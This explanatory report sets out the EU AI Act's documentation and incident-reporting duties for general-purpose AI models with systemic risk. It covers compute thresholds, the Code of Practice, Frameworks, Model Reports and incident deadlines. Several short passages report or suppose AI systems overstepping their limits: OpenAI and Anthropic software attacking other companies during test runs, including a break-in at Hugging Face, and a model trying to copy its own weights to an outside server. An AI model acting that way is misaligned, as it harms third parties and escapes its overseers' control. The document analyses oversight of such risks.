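# EU AI Act documentation and incident-reporting duties for AI models with systemic risk

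## Which models and companies the duties cover

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts take effect in stages that run to 2028. Most of it covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that sorts job applications, with stricter rules where the possible harm is greater. One chapter covers the large models that many of these products run on, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It requires companies to keep documents about their models. For the most capable models, companies must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Companies do not need a licence before they release a model.

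Documentation and reporting duties could give the EU evidence for stronger action later. Whether they will do so became a somewhat more urgent question in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to admit that their software had attacked other companies, unplanned, during test runs, and the Commission has asked both for information, according to an agency report of October 2026, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Commission could use the evidence it collects to enforce the present rules, revise them or argue for stricter ones, but the evidence could also remain confidential and change nothing. How much evidence the duties can yield depends first on which companies they cover.

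### The terms of the Act

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many other systems or applications. Typically, such a model has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of its own training data. This definition appears in *Article 55*, part of an annotated copy of the Act kept online by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which causes difficulty when a model does damage during testing. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose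 if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and the total number used in training is called training compute.

A provider is the person, company, public authority or other body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market, whether for payment or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The Act's scope clause, reproduced with this year's amendments in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers in third countries on the same terms as European ones, so OpenAI in San Francisco and Mistral AI in Paris are subject to the same rules. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from some of the documentation rules,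 but the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that this exemption ends once a model has systemic risk.

The Act defines systemic risk narrowly, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On this wording, a harm that a much weaker model could cause equally well is not a systemic risk, however many people it affects. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the firms that build on it and their customers. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency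 requirements* (2026) include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, damage to fundamental rights and loss of human control over AI.

The AI Office receives the notices and reports. It is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence, so the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission. Its decisions are therefore those of a political executive, not an independent agency. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office, which has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser. The Office also runs a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for firms that build on a model to report its provider. In August 2026 it was hiring as its tasks grew, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission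 Expands Staffing*.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* lists two ways a model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission is to judge with suitable technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. The second is that the Commission decides its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that level. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after the Scientific Panel sends it a "qualified alert".

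Because testing capabilities is slow and open to dispute, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. This is a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose. Compute does not directly measure what a model can do, but a company can estimate it before training from the size of the planned run. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe it as "straightforward for providers to estimate", according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

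Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. A developer planning a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations knows in advance that the model will meet the condition, so on a plain reading the two weeks begin before training has finished, and possibly months before anyone outside the company can use the model. The notice must contain the information that shows the condition is met, including the compute estimate and the method behind it.

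A provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk in the same notice. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the provider must argue that its model, although it meets the condition, presents no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics.

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified it about, it can designate the model itself. It can also designate a model whose training compute falls below the threshold, based on criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools. The provider of a designated model may ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after the decision and only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission confirms the designation, the provider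 must wait another six months before asking again. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces these terms in *Article 52*.

The weakness of this classification is that it relies primarily on companies to report their own models, because they know the training compute and outsiders can only estimate it. The Commission's power to designate models helps only when it learns of a model some other way.

### How many providers that makes

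The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter worked on the assumption that "only about 5-15 providers" would have systemic-risk duties. They wrote this in a July 2025 statement, which opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and said they had repeatedly told the AI Office so. Their examples of models with systemic risk were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

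The chairs worried that the compute threshold would stop matching the definition, which refers to the most advanced models. Those models improve every year, while the threshold is fixed. As training runs grow, models well behind the leaders will cross 10^25, and the chairs cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give companies a fast way to contest the presumption, consider thresholds that take account of capability, and announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

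Hundreds of models could come from a smaller number of companies, since one developer may release several a year. Officials can read the files of ten companies closely, but with several hundred models the same staff would have to skim, and much of what they read would concern models that add little to the risk. Raising the threshold, however, would end reporting for the models that fall below it, and a model one generation behind the leaders can still do whatever the leaders could do a year or two before. The chairs would answer that the Act aims at the frontier and that other rules cover the rest. That is the better reading of the definition, though it leaves the EU knowing less about the models that more people can copy and modify.

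As of October 2026, the Commission has not changed the threshold. Its page on the general-purpose rules still gives it as 10^25 and adds that it is "currently under review". The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary law that it adopts itself and that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months.

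It is hard to establish how many providers the duties bind today. Article 52(6) obliges the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of intellectual property and business secrets, but no such list seems to be public. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* refers only to a "small number" of providers. On the chairs' account, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can safely be included. xAI is likely to be covered too, because the only chapter of the Code it signed is the one written for providers with systemic-risk duties. Outsiders can only guess at any others. The lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that those requests, sent in August 2026, put extra questions on Article 55 to providers of systemic-risk models, so the AI Office must have a working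 list. Until that list is public, nobody outside the Office can check whether a company that ought to be reporting has failed to notify.

### The four duties and the Code of Practice

All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some relief for open-source developers. Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties:

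- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the development of the model, its release or its use;
- to keep track of, document and report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay";
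- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for the physical infrastructure on which it runs.

Only the incident duty explicitly requires a provider to send anything to the AI Office. The article sets no deadline in days and does not define "adequate" or "state of the art". The Code of Practice is meant to fill these gaps. Independent experts wrote it over nine months with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers with systemic-risk duties, and it sets out specific documents, tests and deadlines for the article's four broadly worded duties.

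The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical norm that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Providers that follow such a standard will be formally presumed to comply with the duties it covers, but the Act attaches no such presumption to the Code. The Commission says signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance by other methods. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Under the Act as amended in 2026, they must also keep checking whether it achieves its objectives, and the Commission must publish its assessment of the Code's adequacy.

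As of 9 September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. Many of these firms probably have no model above the threshold, and the safety chapter places no duties on firms without one. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign in July 2025 and is still not on the list, nor are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

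A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all four duties. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In practice, the Commission may still judge such a provider against the Code. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gathers from the August requests that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters in another way. Signatories have promised certain documents by certain dates, in a form that officials can compare across companies. With a company outside the Code, officials must first find out what it does instead and then judge whether that is good enough.

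### When the duties apply

The duties for general-purpose models, including the four in Article 55, have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that first year, it expected providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, though they were already legally required to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk.

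Models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). This group includes all three models that the chairs named as examples, which were already on sale when the chairs wrote in July 2025. Full compliance for those three is due more than two years after release. Most customers will have moved to newer models by then, so the useful records will be about those newer models.

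The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendments, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and in force since 27 July 2026, leave Articles 51 to 55 unchanged, including the threshold, the two-week notice and the four duties. The dates for model providers also stay the same. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* likewise reports that the law as a whole has later deadlines for high-risk systems, some simpler procedures and unchanged core requirements.

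## What providers must document, and what reaches the AI Office

Most of the documentation these duties produce stays with the provider until the AI Office asks for it. Providers send the Office a smaller set without a request, and the public sees even less. This affects what evidence the Office gets, because officials will ask for a document only if they already have a reason to want it.

The Act requires the technical documentation and the record of adversarial testing. Only the Code requires the Framework and the Model Report, which contain most of the information about risk. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, does not have to produce either. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, such a company should instead report how it intends to comply with the Act. All providers must file through EU SEND, a Commission platform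 for confidential documents.

### What the company keeps until asked

Under Article 53(1)(a), providers must keep up-to-date technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and what their evaluations found. They must give it to the AI Office and national authorities "upon request" (European Commission, *Article 53*). Annex XI to the Act sets the minimum contents in two parts, one for every provider and one only for providers of models with systemic risk. The Commission can amend the annex by delegated act as the technology changes. It can also prescribe measurement methods so that different providers' figures are comparable.

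A company needs one such file for each model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which it acquires its general abilities from a mass of data. Whatever the company does to the model afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A company that gives a model further training and sells the result under a new name would therefore update the existing file.

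For the part of Annex XI that applies to all providers, signatories can fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* or record the same information in another layout. The form includes the model's name, versions and release dates, the stages of training, the reasons for the main design choices, the origin of the data, and any methods the company used to find illegal content or bias in it. Most answers are short. The recommended length is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the training process, and about 2,700 words in total for the entries meant for the AI Office.

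The AI Office is entitled to the most exact figures in the Form. It can get the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) to two significant figures, while national authorities and firms that build on the model get a range, such as 50 to 100 billion. The Office gets training compute as a figure like 2.4 × 10^25, but national authorities see only the order of magnitude, so they can tell that a model is near the systemic-risk threshold but hardly which side of it the model is on. The Office can also get the length of the training run in days and in chip-days, while national authorities get a span of months. Both can get the energy used, in megawatt-hours. The Form has no entry for test results or dangerous capabilities.

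Those belong to the other part of Annex XI, for which the Code has a separate rule, Measure 10.1 of the safety chapter. It requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of four things:

- the model's architecture;
- how the model fits into AI systems, as far as the signatory knows;
- the evaluations, with their results and strategies;
- the safety mitigations, meaning measures such as filters on the model's output or training to refuse certain requests.

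Signatories must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* gives the same period for earlier versions of the Form. Officials investigating a 2027 model in 2035 could therefore compare what the company recorded at release with what it recorded later.

Measure 10.1 also obliges signatories to keep track of key risk-management decisions and their reasons for choosing one method over another. They need not hold this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but a file assembled from old messages and meeting notes after an official enquiry has begun is poorer evidence of what managers knew at the time than one finished before release. The ten-year period appears beside the four descriptions, and the measure sets no separate period for the record of decisions.

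When the AI Office requests items in the Form, it must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its tasks at that moment. National authorities must request items through the Office, and do so mainly when checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. Signatories must give firms that build on their models the parts of the Form meant for them without waiting for a request, so these firms can have basic facts about a model before the Office does. If a firm needs more information, the signatory normally has 14 days to answer.

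### The Framework

Signatories send the AI Office two risk documents without being asked. These are separate from the notice described earlier and any serious incident reports, which have their own deadlines. In the more general document, the Framework, a signatory explains how it assesses and limits systemic risks across all its models and, above all, how much risk it is willing to accept.

The signatory expresses this mainly through systemic risk tiers, which are levels of risk defined by what a model can do. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, a signatory might set a lower tier for models that can help an amateur exploit a known software flaw, and a higher one for models that can break into most of a fixed set of well-defended practice networks unaided. The Framework must describe the safeguards each tier would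 require and explain how the signatory uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as tests that understate a model's abilities.

Every signatory must set tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

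Each company sets its own risk limits. The Code lets a signatory update its Framework whenever appropriate, and it prescribes no waiting period before a looser limit takes effect. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accepted that tolerance for risk will vary, but somewhat overstated the case in arguing that criteria fixed in advance stop providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. However, each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the text has changed, and the AI Office must receive the new version within five business days of the company approving it.

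In the Framework, the signatory must also estimate, for every risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and forecasts that several providers have made together, but the signatory must justify it and state its assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates may be the most useful part of the document for a regulator, because they give some warning of when present safeguards will no longer be enough, and officials can later compare them with what happened.

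In the rest of the document, the signatory states when it will run lighter tests between full assessments, for example after a given amount of extra training compute or when more users get access. It also names who in the company is responsible for systemic risk and explains whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

### The Model Report

The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model. The signatory must write it before release, although one report may cover several models if the work on one cannot be understood without the others. Small and medium-sized companies may go into less detail.

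The central requirement, in Measure 7.2, is that the signatory justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it applied. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. A company might write that its conclusion holds only as long as the model cannot run programs on outside computers. The signatory must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision. A regulator can hold a company to such a specific justification more easily than to a general assurance of safety.

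Measure 7.3 covers the evidence for that argument. The signatory must include all model evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored each test and, where applicable, how the scores compare with those of humans. It must also explain how it drew out the model's full abilities, because a weak test set-up can make a dangerous model look harmless. It estimates each risk, and compares the level of risk when safeguards are in place with the level when testers push the model to its limits. The report must also describe the safeguards and their limitations.

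For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must add at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like and whether its scoring is sensible, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 2 per cent of test runs, five random samples have about a 10 per cent chance of including such a run, and officials would need 149 samples for a 95 per cent chance. The Code partly covers this gap by also requiring signatories to supply any particular run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, but this helps only if the company noticed the behaviour. The Office may ask for a larger random sample, but it would first need to suspect a problem.

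The report must also include any available reports by independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Signatories must normally use qualified outside evaluators. If an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody suitable, they may proceed without them. They must then justify the absence in the report and account for the added uncertainty when they assess the risks.

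A signatory may also leave out the external evaluators when the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it already knows well. The test has several parts:

- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- the company foresees no materially different way in which harm could come about;
- the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

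The older model, which the Code calls a safe reference model, has usually been through the full assessment, so the AI Office holds a Model Report on it. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also be the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable, even if nobody has filed a report on it. The exemption is sensible for smaller, weaker models, which would otherwise take up evaluators' time. The company must justify using the exemption in the new model's report, so the Office can at least check the reasoning.

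Other entries cover planned and possible developments. The signatory must describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, how its future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it intends to add. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could change risks more widely, such as a new training method that makes large models cheaper, or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, which would weaken any safeguard that relies on reading it. Measure 7.1 calls for a description of how the company itself uses the model, including to develop, supervise or evaluate other models, and for the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything.

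### Redactions, delays and updates

Signatories must give the AI Office their Framework and Model Report unredacted, except for redactions to the Model Report required by national security laws that bind them. They cannot withhold information because it is a trade secret, since the Office has to keep trade secrets confidential. The security exception could matter if American companies use classified material to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, because a European regulator would find it hard to get those results elsewhere.

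The Model Report is due by the time the model reaches the market. The version of the Code kept by the Future of Life Institute allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory promptly sends an interim report. The interim report contains only the justification under Measure 7.2 and the wider developments under Measure 7.5. During the delay, customers are using the model, and the Office has the company's conclusion but not the test results behind it. Even without a delay, the Code does not require signatories to wait for officials to read anything before releasing a model.

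After release, a signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The Code's examples include a stated condition being met, material changes in the model's abilities or uses, serious incidents or near misses with the same or a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. The signatory should make the update within a reasonable time. If the signatory causes the change, for example by giving the model access to new tools, it must finish the new assessment and the update before customers get the changed version. The Office receives each update within five business days of its approval, though the 15-day delay is also available here.

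At least every six months, a signatory must also update its reports on models that are among its most capable on the market. It can skip this regular update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. A company that replaces its best models two or three times a year may seldom owe a regular update. The AI Office loses little information as long as each new model comes with its own report. It loses more when an older model stays in wide use, because once the model is no longer among the company's most capable, the Office receives an update only when something triggers one.

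### What the company publishes

Articles 53 and 55 require a provider to publish only one document about a model, a summary of the content used to train it. Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories also publish summarised versions of their Framework and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove anything that would undermine a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and of the safeguards. Signatories need not publish a Model Report summary for a model that is similarly safe or safer, or a Framework summary if all their models meet that standard.

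CSET criticised this condition in 2025 because it greatly reduces public scrutiny of providers' safety practices. The size of the reduction depends on what "necessary" means, and the measure does not specify who decides. A company could argue that nothing further is necessary because it has already assessed the risks and the AI Office has the full report. On a wider reading, others also help limit the risk. Firms that build products on the model need to know its weaknesses, and independent researchers can find errors only in results they can see. Under the Code, signatories are also meant to search public sources and consider similar models when assessing their own, which would hardly work if nobody published.

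The wider reading fits the Code better, since its recitals require signatories to interpret it in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But the measure gives outsiders no way to insist on that reading, and in practice each company will decide for itself unless the Commission objects. The condition does not apply to some smaller duties, under which signatories must publish contact details for requests and the criteria they use to select outside evaluators to study a model after release.

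### An invented example

Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training its first model large enough to count as having systemic risk. The model's cumulative training compute unexpectedly passes 10^25 operations on 1 March 2027, and the company releases the model on 1 June.

| Latest date in 2027 | What the company does | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold |
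| 12 April | Confirms its Framework | Four weeks after the notice |
| 19 April | Gives the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 1 June | Releases the model and sends at least an interim Model Report | Report due by release |
| 22 June | Sends the full Model Report, if the delay applies | 15 business days after release |
| December | Sends an updated Model Report | Six months later, unless an exception applies |

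The Framework has a second deadline, two weeks before release, which here would be 18 May, and the earlier of the two applies. If the company had released the model on 20 April, it would have had to confirm the Framework by 6 April.

These dates assume that the company did not foresee crossing the threshold, which will be unusual. The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts, and an estimate above the threshold starts the two-week notice period. If this company had made such an estimate on 1 September 2026, the notice would have been due on 15 September and the Framework on 13 October, more than seven months before release. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must keep monitoring its compute, because later training counts towards the total.

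The Code does not specify when the six months start. The update is due on 1 December if they start at release, and on 22 December if they start with the full report. The company can skip the update if it is about to replace the model with a stronger one on 20 December. If it wants to let the model operate a web browser from September, and this materially changes what the model can do, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before customers get the feature.

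### What the AI Office can learn without asking for more

The AI Office can learn a good deal from what signatories send it unasked. The notices show which very large models are in training and how much compute each will use, to two significant figures. The Frameworks show that one company accepts a level of cyber risk at which another requires stronger safeguards, and when each expects to reach its next risk tier. The Model Reports add the test results and the arguments for release. Nobody else has this material for several competing companies. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter expected the Office to receive "unique information" in this way, and they urged it to use the resulting insights in its work with other governments.

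The same official would know very little about a model between the notice and its release. In the invented example, the Office receives a compute figure in mid-March, a general account of the company's methods in mid-April, and nothing about what this model can do until June. A model that the company uses only internally might never have its own report and would appear, at most, in a general description of future plans in another model's report.

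The documents also do not show whether a company follows its own Framework. At least every 12 months after release, a signatory must assess its Framework and record any failures to follow it, with the reasons. The Code requires it to send the Office the Framework and its updates, but not this assessment. An official could read a model's whole file without learning that staff had skipped a planned test, unless this led to a change in the Framework or the company mentioned it in the Model Report. The company also decides which test results are relevant enough to include.

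The AI Office initially receives far less information from a provider outside the Code than from one that follows it. It gets the provider's notice, its report on how it intends to comply, and reports of any serious incidents. The provider keeps its test results on file until the Office asks for them.

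## How a serious incident must be reported

Article 55(1)(c), as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also tell national authorities where "appropriate", but the article does not define when this applies. The Commission must keep the contents of the reports confidential.

A company that has not signed the Code of Practice must report "without undue delay", the only rule on timing that applies to it. Signatories have also accepted Commitment 9 of the Code, which specifies what to watch for, what to report and by when.

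### What counts as a serious incident

The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, at point 49, covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that results, directly or indirectly, in one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious disruption to the running of critical infrastructure, if it cannot be reversed;
- a breach of duties in EU law that exist to protect fundamental rights;
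- serious damage to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes the definition much broader. For example, if someone poisons a neighbour with a recipe from a chatbot, the chatbot's answer may have indirectly led to the death.

The threshold varies by type of harm. One death is enough, even though a systemic risk must be able to spread at scale. A disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. A cyberattack that blacks out a city for two days would probably qualify because it is likely to injure people or destroy property, but it might not qualify as an infrastructure disruption if engineers restore the power. The definition does not require an infringement of fundamental rights to be serious. Read literally, it would include a small breach of data protection law by a chatbot, and a large provider could have many such breaches.

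The definition refers to an AI system, while the duty to report falls on the provider of a model. Many companies build products on models they did not develop, so a model provider could argue that a fault in a customer's product is the customer's incident. However, the European Commission's *Recital 115* says the provider should report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Its mention of development is also relevant to accidents during testing, such as those of summer 2026. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties by themselves.

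Lawyers seem to have had little trouble with the mismatch between systems and models. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) restated the definition as an incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model. Under the Code, the test is whether the involvement of the signatory's model directly or indirectly led to the harm. This is the sensible reading, because a model almost always reaches people through a system such as a chat service or a programming tool, and the duty would otherwise cover very little. Companies still have some room to dispute remote connections, since the recital requires the model to have caused the incident, while an indirect link satisfies the definition.

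### How a provider is meant to find out

Signatories to the Code commit to having the processes and staff needed to track relevant information before an incident occurs. The Code's reason is that by the time a company learns of one, the records may be scattered, overwritten or lost.

Signatories of the Code must review outside sources, including police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also consider the methods the Code suggests for monitoring a model after release, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find flaws, searches of known malware, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs. In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that analysing how people use a model can be part of this monitoring, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. A company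 can do this when the model runs on its own servers, but it cannot see most uses of a model that anyone can download, so it will depend much more on the police, the press and its customers to learn of incidents.

Signatories must also help users, customers and other outsiders report incidents to the company or the authorities by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the AI Office's own channels, none of which suits an ordinary person harmed by a model. The whistleblower tool and the channel for firms that build on a model are not open to the public. Anyone may use a third, the general complaints tool, but it excludes complaints under Articles 53 to 55. The Office will therefore hear about most harm to the public through the company concerned, unless a journalist or a national authority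 reports it first.

### What the report must contain

Measure 9.2 of the Code, in the version kept by the Future of Life Institute, lists nine items of information. Seven of them belong in the initial report:

- the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation;
- the harm, and the victim or affected group;
- the chain of events that led to the incident;
- the model involved;
- a description of the available material on the model's involvement;
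- what the company has done or intends to do in response;
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The eighth item is a root cause analysis, which describes the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguard that failed or was bypassed. The ninth covers patterns the company has noticed since release that it can reasonably connect with the incident.

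Signatories report all this to the best of their knowledge and must say which items they do not yet have, so they can report early without guessing. They may redact only what other EU law requires them to, and the level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

The last two items are the most valuable to a regulator because they help show whether the same failure could happen again or in another company's model. They also take the longest to prepare, so it is reasonable that the Code does not require them at the start. It is more questionable that the initial report contains only a description of the material on the model's involvement. The company keeps the logs, and officials who want to check its account must ask for them.

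### Deadlines

The deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm.

| Type of harm | Separate heading in Article 3(49)? | Initial report due within |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights and cyberattacks | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes, with serious harm to health | 10 days |
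| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes | 15 days |

The Code sets deadlines for Frameworks and Model Reports in business days, but its deadlines for serious incident reports are in days, so weekends appear to count. It allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, which may be long after the harm occurred. A company might read about a break-in at a bank and have nothing to report until the bank's investigators send it evidence that the attackers used its model.

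The company must report if it has established a causal link between its model and the harm, or if it suspects one "with reasonable likelihood". This fits a little awkwardly with the deadline, which runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A company could say that it had only a suspicion on Monday and became aware two weeks later, after searching its logs. The better reading is that the days run from the reasonable suspicion, since making suspicion sufficient would otherwise achieve nothing. The Code also doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, and an engineer may well notice the problem several days before the legal department hears of it.

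While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one, updating it and adding any information that has become available. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The Code sets no deadline for resolving an incident, so the Office could receive updates for a year without a root cause analysis if the signatory says the analysis is not ready.

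If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the signatory may include them in its reports on the first incident, provided it meets the deadlines for that incident. This saves work when, for example, criminals use the same trick against twenty firms in a week. Officials would need to count the incidents in each report to know the total.

Signatories must keep their records for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later, but they keep a model's main documentation for ten years. In 2035, the Office could therefore still ask for the test results of a model released in 2027, but the company might already have deleted its internal notes on an incident that happened a few months after release.

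Outsiders usually cannot check whether a company met its deadline. In September 2026, for instance, the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but declined to say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

### Cyber breaches and near misses

The Code sets a separate reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but Article 3(49) of the Act does not list them among the harms that define a serious incident. The Code's glossary provides that the Act's definition prevails where the Act defines a term. On a strict reading, a signatory therefore has to report a breach only if it also led to one of those harms.

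Many breaches would pass that test. The theft of medical records may infringe the patients' right to data protection, and an attack that destroys a firm's files may seriously harm its property. It is less clear whether the test covers break-ins that leave little lasting damage, or the copying of a model's weights, the numerical values that make up the trained model. If an intruder has copied the weights but not yet used them, nobody has been hurt and the owner still has the originals. Yet the Code lists this event as an example of what to report within five days.

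The drafters evidently wanted the Office to be told of such thefts, with good reason, because a stolen model can do harm for years with its safeguards removed. A careful signatory will report them, but a company outside the Code can reasonably argue that it need not, because only the Act binds it. Whether the Act itself requires a report matters most for attacks by the models themselves. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, judge that OpenAI's July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

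The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, if a model tries to send its own weights to an outside server and a firewall blocks the attempt, the company need not file an incident report. Near misses appear only under the ninth item, as examples of patterns linked to an incident that did happen, and the company may provide them as aggregate figures.

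Signatories must still take near misses into account when they identify the risks of their models. They must reassess their Framework if near misses are likely to indicate that a model's risks are unacceptable. If a signatory then changes its Framework or updates a Model Report, the Office sees the change but may never learn of the near misses that prompted it.

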